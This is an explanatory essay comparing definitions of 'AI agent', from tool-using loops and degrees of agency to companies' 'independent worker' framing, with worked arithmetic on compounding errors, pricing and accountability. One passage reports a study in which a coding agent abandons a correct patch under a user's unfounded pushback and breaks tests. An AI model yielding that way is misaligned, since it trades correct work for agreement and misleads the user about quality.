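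Many shops would do best with a mixture of fixed code and model control. If the programmer puts the checks on ownership, date and price inside the refund tool, the checks run regardless of what the model outputs, and the model can still sort out a mistyped number. Ou (2026), in *What is an AI agent?*, an article from the software company LangChain, describes this mixture as the usual choice in production. Ou recommends fixed code for steps with clear requirements, and model control where the program has to interpret free text or choose the next action. Anthropic's examples also include this kind of work under both workflows and agents. Refund requests appear under routing, which is a type of workflow, and customer support appears in an appendix on promising uses of agents.

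### Twenty steps at 95 per cent

Anthropic warns that the autonomy of agents brings higher costs and "the potential for compounding errors". Huyen's figures for ten and a hundred steps follow from a general formula. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is:

P(all succeed) = *pⁿ*, so 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A system that is right 95% of the time at each step would therefore finish only about 36% of its twenty-step tasks. To finish 90% of them, it would need to be right about 99.5% of the time at each step. Even at 99%, the chance of a flawless run falls below half at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. The refund workflow makes only two model calls, so at 95% per call it would succeed about 90% of the time, provided the code is sound. This arithmetic favors workflows because they give the model fewer chances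 to make a mistake. Prompt chaining also makes each call easier, which should raise *p*.

The 36% figure assumes that the steps are independent, but in a loop they are not, because each call reads the results of earlier calls. Suppose an agent either understands a job and gets all twenty steps right, or misunderstands it and gets all twenty wrong. If it understands 95% of jobs, each step is right 95% of the time and 95% of runs are flawless. Now suppose instead that every run contains exactly one mistake, at a random step. Each step is still right 95% of the time, but no run is flawless. A per-step success rate of 95% is therefore compatible with anything from 0 to 95% flawless runs.

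Feedback changes the odds in a more systematic way. Suppose that a check, such as a test suite, follows each step. It catches a mistake with probability *d*, and the model then gets one more try with the same chance of success. The step now ends correctly with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*. A check can also do harm, if it rejects correct work and the model then spoils it. With *p* = 0.95 and made-up values for the checks, the results over twenty steps are:

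| Feedback after each step | Chance that a step ends correctly | Chance that all twenty do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Catches half of the mistakes | 97.4% | 59% |
| Catches nine mistakes in ten | 99.3% | 86% |
| Catches no mistakes and wrongly rejects 4% of correct steps, half of which the model then spoils | 93.1% | 24% |

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a real counterpart to the last row. A coding agent has written a working patch. The user says it is wrong but gives no failing case, and the agent rewrites the code and breaks three tests. If told to stand firm, the agent may ignore real defects. The paper instead proposes having the agent record its main claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's next message, so that it has an earlier assessment to consult.

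Evidence on how well agents recover from mistakes is mixed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) measured how success falls as tasks get longer, with length defined as the time a human would need. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant rate of failure per minute of human time fitted those results well. At a constant rate, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task would have a 25% chance of finishing a task twice as long. Ord took the fit as a sign that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

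In 2026 Ord withdrew the idea of a constant failure rate, after further analysis suggested that the rate declines as a task goes on. The decline could mean that agents recover from mistakes, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. If an agent has a failure rate of 10% per hour on fifty easy tasks and 50% per hour on fifty hard ones, it fails on 30 of the hundred in the first hour. Most of the remaining tasks are easy, so the overall failure rate drops to 24% in the second hour and 19% in the third, although the agent got no better at either kind.

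Step-by-step records are more direct evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents seldom noticed their mistakes and often could not recover from the first one. However, agents presumably make more mistakes on harder tasks, where they would struggle to recover anyway.

How well an agent chooses its next step depends heavily on the quality of the feedback it gets. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes far better than an early GPT-4 model, which tended to repeat unsuccessful actions. The newer models still struggled in settings without clear feedback. A coding agent can run tests, and the refund agent gets a reliable answer when it looks up a number that doesn't exist. But the refund agent can't reliably check whether the kettle arrived cracked, even by going through the loop again.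 Workflows can include checks too, as in the evaluator-optimizer pattern, but developers have to decide beforehand what happens when a check fails.

### Agency as a matter of degree

A programmer can give a model more control than the five-step workflow does but less than the open loop does, so many engineers prefer to ask how much of an agent a system is. In LangChain's *What is an agent?* (2024), Harrison Chase defined an agent as a system that uses an LLM "to decide the control flow of an application", meaning the order in which the program's steps run. He considers a system more "agentic" the more the LLM determines how the system behaves.

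Ou's 2026 article keeps this definition and breaks it into three questions: who decides the output of each step, which step comes next, and what steps are available. The answers give six levels. Applied to the shop, they could look like this:

| Level | A refund system at this level |
|---|---|
| Hand-written code | The customer fills in a form and code applies the rule |
| Single model call | Code handles the refund and a model writes the reply |
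| Chain | Several model calls run in a fixed order, as in the five-step workflow |
| Router | A model's output selects one of several branches, such as refund, exchange or complaint |
| State machine | The model can also return to earlier steps, and its output determines when the case is finished |
| Autonomous agent | The model can also write a new tool, for instance one that matches mistyped order numbers, and save it for later cases |

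The top level is rarer than its name suggests. LangChain's example is Voyager, a research system that wrote programs for skills in Minecraft, then stored and reused them. An ordinary agent that calls a fixed set of tools in a loop would be closer to the state machine.

Routers count as agents under some definitions but not others. A program in which a model sorts mail into three queues is strictly an agent under LangChain's definition, because the model chooses the branch. Anthropic would call it a workflow, and the engineers who require tools in a loop wouldn't call it an agent either. Chase admitted that a simple router fits his definition but not most people's idea of an agent. He planned to answer questions about what an agent is by talking about what it means to be agentic.

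He took that approach from the AI researcher Andrew Ng. *Welcoming Diverse Approaches Keeps Machine Learning Strong* (Ng, 2024) describes a "gray zone" between prompting a model once, which is clearly not an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps, which clearly is. Ng avoided drawing a line between them partly for social reasons. Some statistics departments had dismissed the new machine learning methods as not really statistics, and the field grew up mostly in computer science, where he couldn't recall senior researchers in machine learning ever telling someone "that's not machine learning!" Calling systems "agentic" to different degrees would let everyone who builds them join in.

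This is a good argument for a welcoming research field, but a word that excludes nobody doesn't tell a reader much about a particular system. Ng also reported in 2024 that mainly technical people said "agentic", so he was more likely to read an article that used the word because it was less likely to be "marketing fluff". In a later interview, Salesforce's *Andrew Ng on Building with AI*, he said that marketers were now labelling everything "agentic", but that productive uses had also grown very quickly.

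Ou compares the levels to those for self-driving cars. The AI industry has not agreed on a numbered scale, but the car industry has, so engineers don't argue, she writes, over whether a Level 2 driver-assistance system is "really" self-driving.

### Bent's three requirements and five dimensions

In a 2025 proposal, Brinnae Bent gives three requirements a system must meet to count as an agent and five dimensions that describe how much of an agent it is. Bent calls this degree "agenticness" and avoids "agency", which is associated with philosophical ideas about acting intentionally.

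The first requirement is a measurable effect on the environment, which means the system must be able to take actions that "meaningfully and persistently" change it. This rules out a basic chatbot. The second is goal-directed behaviour. The system's objectives may come from outside or inside it, but it must pursue them through multi-step planning and adapt them to circumstances. The third is state awareness, which means the system must maintain and update a representation of its environment, keep it between interactions and use it in later decisions.

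Each dimension has three levels, which Bent explains mostly through examples:

| Dimension | Threshold | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | A robotic arm picks up certain parts from set places | A delivery robot steers around obstacles | A household robot cooks from spoken instructions |
| Goal-directed behaviour | A stock system reorganises a warehouse when urgent orders arrive | A project assistant balances deadlines against workloads | A teaching system forms and revises objectives for each student |
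| Temporal coherence (consistent operation over time) | A smart home keeps recent temperature preferences | A personal assistant keeps track of tasks across conversations | A research system draws on approaches that failed months earlier |
| Learning and adaptation | A document sorter improves through periodic retraining | A quality-control system adjusts to new product variations | A traffic system transfers strategies between districts |
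| Autonomy | A trading program follows preset fallbacks | An inspection drone chooses among ways to recover from a fault | A factory controller works out responses to new kinds of failure |

Earlier scales, including one by researchers at OpenAI, already covered goals, environments, adaptability and independence, so Bent's main addition is temporal coherence. She applies the framework to systems as different as an LLM personal assistant and a robot vacuum cleaner. The assistant is intermediate on everything except learning, where it is at the threshold. The vacuum cleaner is at the threshold for environment and goals, but intermediate for temporal coherence and autonomy, because it stores maps and returns to its charger. It therefore matches the assistant on autonomy, even though it is a less sophisticated system.

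A research agent that searches for an hour and writes a report may fail the first of the three requirements, because it changes little in its environment except by producing text. Yet engineers regard such systems as typical agents. The refund agent passes the first requirement because it moves money. Its context lasts for only one conversation, so it may or may not pass the third, depending on what counts as an interaction.

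Bent doesn't keep the two parts of the framework fully separate either. She excludes old-fashioned expert systems partly because they cannot learn, yet learning is a dimension, not a requirement. She treats the vacuum cleaner as an agent even though she says it cannot improve with experience, which would seem to put it below the lowest level of learning. Her robotic arm with its set places also looks close to the robot on a preset path that *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* excludes.

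She anticipates the objection that a stricter definition would stifle research, and replies that the word's current breadth hinders discussion more than it helps. She responds to the concern that five dimensions oversimplify by saying that others can add more. She doesn't expect anyone to enforce the framework, but hopes researchers will adopt it because they find it useful. She concedes that it needs quantitative measures and that her ratings are illustrative.

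### Tests for the five dimensions

Mia Lassiter and Bent published a compendium of such measures in September 2026. It sorts existing tests and formulas under the five dimensions and links them to a public website. Some are easy to apply, such as the loop rate, which is the share of an agent's steps that only repeat earlier actions or states. An agent that takes ten steps but visits only seven different states has a loop rate of 1 − 7/10, or 30%.

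Lassiter and Bent also use a measure from Rabanser and colleagues that compares the order of actions across repeated runs. Suppose the refund agent confirms, restocks and pays on one run; confirms, pays and restocks on another; and only pays on a third. Turning any of these sequences into another takes two single-action changes. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives a distance of two thirds for each pair, so the consistency score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The five-step workflow would score a perfect 1 on repeated identical requests.

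That result shows a problem with using these tests to measure how agentic a system is. The compendium lists consistency under environmental interaction, a dimension on which more sophisticated agents are supposed to rank higher. But a program with no choice about its next step will always do best on this test. A high score shows that a system is predictable, which a shop may well want, but is little evidence of how agentic it is. Many of the other measures, such as cost per task or success when a tool fails, likewise assess how well a system does its job.

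Lassiter and Bent report several rival scales of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank systems by how many tasks they can do without supervision. Morris and colleagues rank the role of the AI, from "tool" through "consultant", "collaborator" and "expert" to "agent". They reserve "agent" for fully autonomous AI, so the compendium has to add that most AI agents aren't fully autonomous. Feng and colleagues rank the role of the user, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who can only watch.

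Feng and colleagues argue that designers can set autonomy separately from capability. For example, if the shop requires an employee to approve every action the refund agent takes, the agent drops to about the lowest of Feng's levels, even though its model and tools stay the same. A test of the model alone couldn't detect the change. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) likewise separates the model's competence, its integration with a harness, and the authority that a deployment grants it.

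So people can measure many of the ingredients, but nobody has shown how to combine them into one number that means the same thing for a vacuum cleaner and a coding agent. Engineers can mostly do without such a number. Chase's reasons for grading systems are practical: as the model controls more of the flow, developers need to run tests several times, inspect intermediate steps, and be able to intervene in a long run. LangChain sells software for these purposes, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the advice is sensible. A developer can act on it after answering Ou's three questions about one system, without ranking that system against all others. Anthropic's advice, to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves the results, requires even less.

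Researchers who compare systems and officials who write rules have more reason to want common measures. Two benchmarks for "agents" may test quite different abilities, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) takes up Bent's warning that a poor definition could mislead policymakers. For both groups, a description along several dimensions would probably be more useful than a total score.

### Goals from inside and outside

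The scales assume that today's LLM systems are agents at least to some degree. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that these systems fit any of the usual criteria well. They argue that an agent has to remain identifiable as the same thing over time, but a language model keeps no state between calls, can give different outputs for the same input, and may change course when its input is slightly reworded. Adding earlier messages to the context carries the text forward without giving the model a lasting state. They don't oppose using such systems, but want developers to measure the systems' stability before and during deployment.

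The argument about state works best if "agent" means the model alone. If it means the whole program, including the harness and its stored files, then the agent keeps state, as most software does. The other two complaints apply under either definition.

Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, go further and reject the arrangement of model and harness as a basis for agency. They argue that genuine agency requires goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning, all "internalized within the system itself". Developers cannot supply these through external scaffolding, the software and instructions built around a model. The paper calls systems whose competence comes from engineered workflows *agentic* and systems whose abilities arise from within *agentive*. In their view, only agentive systems could act with true autonomy in the open world.

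By this standard, the refund agent only looks like an agent. The shop's programmer wrote the paragraph that gives it its goal and its identity as the shop's representative. The harness sets its limits, and it learns nothing from one customer that it could use with the next. Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents matters much less here, since both rely on structures that engineers built around the model.

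Xing and colleagues also propose a design that would qualify. It would break large goals into smaller ones, have an identity that evolves, and try out actions in a separately trained model of the world. Downes (2026) quotes their description of learning as "continuous and endogenous". The system would update its own parameters from experience while in use and train on experiences it simulates. In a comment posted with *Critique of Agent Model*, its submitter argues that progress will come from "models that can harness themselves".

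The new adjective may not clear up much, because papers define such words differently and readers have to check which definition applies. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) uses "agentic" for systems that can evaluate and revise their own goals, which is close to what Xing and colleagues call agentive. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, use "agentic" for LLM-based agents and "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce themselves, at present only living things.

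Engineers can answer the stricter view without claiming that their systems have an inner life. The oldest reply comes from the legal meaning of "agent". A travel agent books the trip the client wants, and would be a worse agent for substituting a different destination. Bent's framework allows an agent's goals to come from outside for much the same reason. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, a forum essay, argues that a system could make useful plans toward a user's goals without having goals of its own in a meaningful sense. Calling such a system an agent describes the work it does. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper for software engineers, also distinguishes the current technical term "agentic" from the philosophical notion of agency, though it holds that engineers should think about both.

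Independence is also a difficult standard for people to meet. According to ABC 17 News, Ann Mische, a sociologist who has written a journal article on defining agency, is sceptical of the word "agentic" for AI. She says people often conflate agency with autonomy, but she also questions whether humans are autonomous at all.

The boundary between inside and outside is hard to draw for software as well. A developer who trains a goal into a model also supplies it from outside, but earlier and in a form that is harder to read. The remaining distinction is mainly an engineering claim that a system with built-in goals and self-regulation will cope better with situations its designers didn't foresee. Experiments could test that claim, and engineers could accept a positive result without giving up their use of "agent". They might still prefer external goals for many jobs. If the shop lowers its refund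 limit from 200 euros to 150, the programmer of today's refund agent can change one number in its instructions. If the limit were trained into the model, the programmer would have to retrain the model and then check that it followed the new limit.

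## Software that works independently, the companies' definition

Companies that sell agents usually define them by the work they do for a customer and leave out how the software chooses its steps. When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a typical definition of agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently" and explained, "You give them a task and they go off and do it." Operator, which OpenAI called its first agent, controlled a web browser to do things like book a restaurant table. In practice it often asked users to confirm a step, and in OpenAI's demonstration a person took over to enter the credit card details.

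OpenAI kept the wording in the press pack for DevDay, its developer conference in October 2025, defining an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user". Willison (2025), who had just settled on defining agents by their use of tools in a loop, complained that this made the term less clear. In 2026 OpenAI's cookbook, a collection of programming examples, still introduced agents with nearly the same sentence.

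Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, prefers the term "digital labor". According to SiliconANGLE's *Dawn of digital labor* (2024), Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, sees a multitrillion-dollar opportunity in it. Lee's *What Is Digital Labor?*, an article on Salesforce's website, describes digital workers as "virtual employees" and quotes Benioff as saying that the company had sold only software until then but was "now providing digital workers."

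Salesforce's definitions of an agent vary in strictness. *Everything You Need to Know About AI Agents in 2026* requires that the system take action for a business "without needing continuous human input". Duraipandian's *What Are AI Agents?*, also on a Salesforce site, requires only that it understand and answer customer enquiries "without human intervention". A program that tells customers a shop's opening hours meets only the second definition, because it takes no action. A system that does a day's work and checks with a manager every hour meets the first, but those checks arguably count as human intervention under the second.

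Microsoft distinguishes agents from AI assistants, according to Slashdot's *'No One Knows What the Hell an AI Agent Is'*, a summary of a March 2025 TechCrunch article. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted at the time that agents would replace some knowledge work. Google uses "agent" both for the flows in Workspace, whose steps the user arranges beforehand, and for Jules, an "asynchronous coding agent" that works on software while the programmer does something else. Ryan Salva, a product director at Google, told TechCrunch that the industry had overused the word until it was "almost nonsensical".

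By 2026 OpenAI was describing agents more as colleagues, a more modest picture than software that does the job on its own. In February it launched Frontier, a platform for managing what it calls "AI coworkers", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Platform to Help Companies Deploy ‘AI Coworkers’* (2026) reported. In November, OpenAI's page for Frontier also offered "AI teammates" and one system of access controls for both employees and AI coworkers. In April the company released workspace agents, which teams can build and share. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presents them as able to take on many of the tasks people already do at work, and as a step toward AI that "works alongside people".

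### OpenAI's several meanings

OpenAI has also used "agent" in other ways, sometimes on the same page. Its *New tools for building agents* (March 2025) first defines agents by what they get done, as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users". Further down, it introduces the Agents SDK, a library of ready-made code for programmers, and defines agents by what the programmer sets up, as "easily configurable LLMs with clear instructions and built-in tools".

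OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* starts from the independence definition and adds that the model must control the steps of the work, recognise when the work is complete, and hand control back to the user if it fails. These conditions exclude simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative. Later, OpenAI calls a while-loop central to how an agent functions. The guide therefore combines the companies' definition with LangChain's idea of control flow and the engineers' loop, and a reader could take any of the three as the official definition.

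OpenAI's guides for beginners are hard to reconcile with each other. *Building agents* defines an agent as an AI system with instructions, guardrails (rules on what it should not do) and tools for taking action. If a system only answers questions, "you can't really call it an agent". But the first agent that programmers build in OpenAI's *Quickstart* is a history tutor with no tools, which they ask when the Roman Empire fell. Another page of OpenAI's SDK documentation includes a "Haiku Agent" whose only instruction is to answer in haiku.

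OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents*, written for managers in late 2025, calls the term "still fuzzy". It defines an agent as a system that can plan, decide and act independently within guardrails set by humans. A chatbot that uses a tool call to look up the company's travel policy is not an agent by this definition, because it couldn't go on to plan a team's trip. Deep research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports, counts as an agent even though it uses only one tool. OpenAI distinguishes the two by their ability to plan, since both use tools to answer questions.

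"Agent" is also a product name. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced a mode in ChatGPT that combined Operator's browser with deep research and a computer of its own. Someone who said "use the agent" that summer may have meant this mode, which was an option in a menu. Willison says he knows of no bigger single source of confusion about the word than OpenAI.

A commenter on the Slashdot summary argued that the definitions don't really conflict, because agents do things while chatbots only talk. That is a fair reading of OpenAI's announcements and guides, which differ mostly in how much they specify, but it doesn't fit the SDK's history tutor, which only talks. Programmers will rarely mind the mismatch, since they can see that `Agent` in the code is the name of a component.

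### The case for judging by results

The shop owner from the refund example wants to know how many requests the system settles correctly, how many it passes to an employee, and how much each request costs. When the order number was right, the five-step workflow and the looping agent did nearly the same thing, so an owner who had never seen the code would have no reason to pay more for either.

Guido Appenzeller, Matt Bornstein and Yoko Li, partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, came to a similar view in an April 2025 podcast episode, also called *What Is an AI Agent?* Li described an agent as several functions with language models in between. When Appenzeller asked, "So from the outside, would I care?", Li said you wouldn't.

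A buyer can also check results without access to the program. Lee reports that Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, resolves 83% of the queries on the company's help site without passing them to a person. This figure is useful whether the software runs a loop, a workflow or something else, though a buyer would want to know how Salesforce counts customers who give up. The engineers' definition provides no comparable number, because good and bad agents run the same loop.

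A definition based on results can also remain valid when the technology changes. OpenAI's sentence about independent work has hardly changed since early 2025, although its products have. Operator worked through a browser. ChatGPT agent added a command line and direct connections to other programs, and OpenAI has since marked that product's launch announcement as outdated. Workspace agents run on Codex in the cloud, can start on a schedule and keep a memory. All three do work on a user's behalf. So far the tools-in-a-loop definition also still applies, so the advantage is partly hypothetical. The advantage would become real if developers dropped the loop, for example by training planning and self-regulation into the model itself, as Xing and colleagues want. Customers could still call the result an agent if it did the same work.

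The weakness of this definition is its breadth. A payroll program works independently on behalf of its user, and so does a dishwasher. OpenAI's practical guide excludes them by requiring that an LLM control the steps, but the definition then depends on how the software is built as well as on what it does. If only the result counts, a company could also sell a web form with human workers behind it as an AI agent. Bornstein joked that he would accept that agents exist once humans could be connected to servers and called like functions. Appenzeller pointed out that Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, already works that way.

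The companies also need to specify how independently the software must work. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before making a purchase, to require a user's supervision for some tasks such as sending email, and to refuse bank transfers. The owner of a workspace agent can require approval before it edits a spreadsheet. If independence means that nobody steps in, many products on sale don't always meet the definition. A looser reading, that nobody has to approve every step, would include a Google flow that runs on Monday mornings. The companies could fix this by naming a task and a rate that a buyer can test, such as "settles 80 of every 100 refund requests with no employee involved".

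### The comparison with an employee

Andrej Karpathy's version of the companies' definition is more demanding. In October 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that people should think of an agent "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire". He asked when Patel would prefer to have an agent such as Claude or Codex do his colleagues' work. Karpathy said agents couldn't do it yet because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well and didn't remember what people told them. He thought working through these problems would take "about a decade".

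He had just tried coding agents on his own project, nanochat, and found them unhelpful. They were good at boilerplate, the standard code that appears all over the internet, but they kept misinterpreting nanochat's unusual code because they treated it as if it were written the typical way.

Karpathy uses the employee as a standard that products of the time failed to meet, while Salesforce and OpenAI use "virtual employees" and "AI coworkers" to describe what they already sell. However, Lee writes that digital labour lacks empathy, so it doesn't suit counselling, and that it can't yet take account of the longer-term consequences of its actions. An employer might reasonably hire a person with the same limits for some tasks but not others.

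Oracle's *What Are AI Agents?*, written by Art Wittman in December 2024, compares an agent to a new assistant. People decide how much autonomy it has and may extend that autonomy "as proficiency is proven". OpenAI's guide for managers similarly advises staff to brief an agent as they would a colleague and to review its work afterwards. This advice about delegation doesn't depend on whether the software resembles a person in other ways. The comparison is more doubtful as a description of the software, because a new assistant can ask colleagues how things are done and usually remembers the answer, which an agent may not do. Buyers who expect this from an agent need to check whether the product keeps notes and who corrects them.

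### Pricing an agent against a salary

Comparing software with a worker also affects what a company can charge for it. Appenzeller said he had heard several startups pitch a $30,000 agent as a replacement for a worker who earns $50,000 a year. He found the pitch compelling at first glance, and of some value early in a product's life, because buyers understand it easily. If the same company called its product a chatbot, buyers would compare its price with that of other chatbots. *Can AI Agents Finally Fix Customer Support?* (Zhang, Tan and Harris, 2024), an earlier episode of the same podcast, presented pricing as one of the advantages that agents give startups over established companies.

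Appenzeller doubted that such prices could last, since competition tends to push prices down towards the cost of producing one more unit. He used to pay a translator for a page of text, but now uses ChatGPT for a tiny fraction of a cent.

A rough calculation shows how far apart the two prices can be. Suppose an agent reads 46,500 tokens to settle a refund case, the same total as the coding agent that repaired the discount, and writes 1,000. In March 2025 OpenAI charged $3 per million tokens read and $12 per million written for its computer-use tool, so the case would cost about 15 cents. A worker who settles 50 cases a day for 230 days settles 11,500 a year. The model fees for those cases would be about $1,700, compared with the $30,000 in the pitch. The seller also has to pay for development, support and failed attempts, but a competitor could still charge much less.

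The pitch leaves out the customer's cost of checking the agent's work. If another employee paid $50,000 a year spends 40% of their time checking it, the $20,000 annual saving is gone.

Bornstein thought most buyers already knew how simple the software was, and that many sellers were in practice charging the cost of computing plus a premium. OpenAI's pricing is consistent with this view. The company markets agents as coworkers, but since May 2026 it has charged for workspace agents in credits.

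None of the three partners thought that agents were replacing whole workers in 2025. Li knew of voice agents that had taken over some receptionist work, but said that companies were mostly hiring more slowly instead of dismissing people. Appenzeller expected that in most cases one person with AI would do the work of two. If so, the comparison with a salary has some basis, since the employer does save one, but the remaining employee helps produce the saving. Appenzeller wondered how much of the debate about agents was "driven by marketing and pricing". His doubts are more persuasive because his firm invests in companies that benefit from the higher price.

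### Whether software has to answer for its work

Willison's least favourite definition treats agents as replacements for human staff. In September 2025 he wrote that this kind of agent "remains science fiction", and gave accountability as the reason. He argued that people can take responsibility for their actions and learn from their mistakes, whereas putting an AI agent on a performance improvement plan makes no sense. He quoted a 1979 IBM training slide, according to which a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore shouldn't make management decisions.

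Engineers can improve how software learns from mistakes. OpenAI advertises that its workspace agents remember what they have learned and get better as teams correct them. But no increase in ability would make a program responsible, because it would still have no job to lose or reputation to protect. So if replacement is impossible because software lacks responsibility, better models won't help, and "science fiction" is the wrong phrase, since it suggests that the technology might arrive one day.

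This objection doesn't undermine the companies' definition. Altman's agents "do work for you", and people often delegate work to things that can't take the blame for it. If the refund agent sends a lamp refund to a stranger, the shop bears the loss and has to answer to the customer, just as it would if a new employee made the mistake. The shop can't discipline the agent, but it can change the instructions, lower the refund limit or stop using the product. Even the IBM slide forbids computers only from making management decisions, so they could still do the clerical work that companies bought them for in 1979.

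The objection is much stronger against replacing staff. In many jobs, the employer is partly paying for a particular person to check the figures, sign the accounts and explain them if someone asks. Software can prepare the accounts without taking on that responsibility. OpenAI's accounting team uses an agent for much of its month-end work, and the agent also produces the documents people need to review the result. The company advises managers to decide who maintains each agent, and Frontier records agents' actions so that people can audit them. These arrangements keep the responsibility with people, which supports Willison on the narrower point.

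Accountability weakens the word "independently" in the companies' definition. Someone who has to answer for an agent's work has a reason to inspect it, and the more carefully they inspect it, the less independent the agent is. A company can let an agent work alone where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. For other work, accountability limits how much independence a sensible buyer will allow, however good the model is.

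### Worker-like agents since 2025

The 2025 judgements about what agents could do now look too sweeping. After Karpathy's interview, Willison agreed that agents wouldn't replace people that year, but added that coding agents that were really good at running tools in a loop "are here already".

When OpenAI announced workspace agents in April 2026, it described agents that did parts of office jobs for its own staff. The accounting team's agent prepares journal entries, reconciles balance sheets and analyses variances, all within minutes. Another agent answers employees' questions in Slack, a workplace chat program, and can file a ticket when it finds a new issue. If workspace agents remember corrections as well as OpenAI advertises, they also address one of Karpathy's complaints, six months after he predicted that fixing agents' shortcomings would take about a decade.

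People still supervised this work. OpenAI doesn't report how much time they spent checking it, so an employer can't tell from these examples how many fewer people it would need. The agents can still be doing a worker's job under supervision, since most employees have a supervisor too. By that standard, "coworker" describes them better than Altman's "independently" does.

In the same announcement, a customer, Ankur Bhatt of the software company Rippling, describes an agent that also does one part of a job. It works in the background, researching customers, summarising sales calls and posting briefings for the sales team. This work used to take each salesperson five or six hours a week, or 12.5 to 15% of a 40-hour week. The salespeople still do the rest of the job.

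OpenAI presumably picked successful examples for its announcement, which gives no failure rates. Staffing decisions are harder to cherry-pick. Lee reports that Benioff said Salesforce was debating whether it needed to hire more software engineers, because agents had made the existing ones more productive. She adds that the company could retrain some of its service staff for other roles, such as sales. Both examples are closer to Li's account of slower hiring than to the startups' pitch, in which a $30,000 agent replaces a whole worker.

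## Eight systems judged by each definition

The table below applies the definitions to eight systems. The thermostat and the chatbot without tools are generic examples. The chatbot with web search is Claude with Anthropic's search tool. The scripted office program is a Google flow that posts a message in Google Chat whenever an email arrives from a certain address, and the fixed LLM workflow is a Google flow in which Gemini also drafts a reply. The coding agent is Claude Code. The browser agent is Claude in Chrome, which operates web pages in the user's browser. The lead agent is the part of Anthropic's research product that assigns parts of a search to subagents.

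To count as working independently, a system must be one that "can do work independently on behalf of the user", wording Willison copied from OpenAI's DevDay press pack. To count as having goals of its own, its goals must be "somewhat intrinsic to the agent", a requirement of the stronger definitions that *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) mentions. The paper's own working definition accepts goals of any origin.

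| System | Acts in an environment | Uses tools in a loop | Directs its own process | Works independently for a user | Meets Bent's three minimum requirements | Has goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| Chatbot without tools | Doubtful | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chatbot with web search | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
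| Scripted office program | Yes | No | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| Fixed LLM workflow | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on settings | Depends on settings | No |
| Browser agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on settings | Doubtful | No |
| Lead agent with subagents | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Every system except the chatbot without tools clearly meets at least one definition, but none meets them all. The chatbot's one doubtful rating is generous. Russell and Norvig's wording lets someone view a reply on a screen as an action, but Bent rules out basic chatbots because they only turn inputs into outputs.

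The last column, whether a system has goals of its own, hardly distinguishes the eight systems. A person sets a thermostat's goal with the dial and gives Claude Code its goal in a request. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) describes the functions of current AI systems as mostly imposed from outside, though a system may break a large objective, such as managing a meeting, into scheduling, an agenda and a summary. The lead agent is a doubtful case because it writes tasks for its subagents that no person typed. Those tasks still serve the user's question, so people who require an agent to have its own goals would probably not count it as one either.

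The thermostat fails Bent's definition because it doesn't plan in several steps, though a more advanced one might be a borderline case, like the smart-home system among Bent's examples. Claude in Chrome clearly changes its environment when it fills in a form, but its state awareness is as uncertain as the refund agent's, for the same reason. The saved site permissions described in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* record what the user allowed, not the state of a website.

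### Whether an agent must contain a language model

The thermostat and the scripted flow both work unattended for someone, so they literally fit OpenAI's sentence. They are doubtful cases only because OpenAI was defining an "AI agent". Willison's definition is similarly restricted. It begins "An LLM agent" and leaves open whether there are other kinds, so he could keep it and still agree with a textbook author that a thermostat is an agent.

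Wissuchek and Zschech wanted a classification that would work for any technology. They call a system agentic to the degree that it interacts with its surroundings, runs without outside control, adapts, and follows goals. It needs neither a language model nor mental states. An ordinary thermostat rates high for running without outside control but low for adapting.

In *Validity Is What You Need*, Benthall and Clark (2025) define agentic AI as a way of delivering software, comparable to renting it as an online service, in which an application takes several connected steps inside a company's business. They say a robot that explored the deep sea by itself would not qualify. An application doesn't need an LLM to qualify. They expect that once a company can measure whether an application does its job, simpler and faster models could often replace the LLM.

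Suppose the shop replaces the language model in its refund agent with a small classifier and some rules that settle exactly the same requests, and customers notice no difference. Benthall and Clark could still call the system agentic AI, but it would no longer be an agent under the tools-in-a-loop definition.

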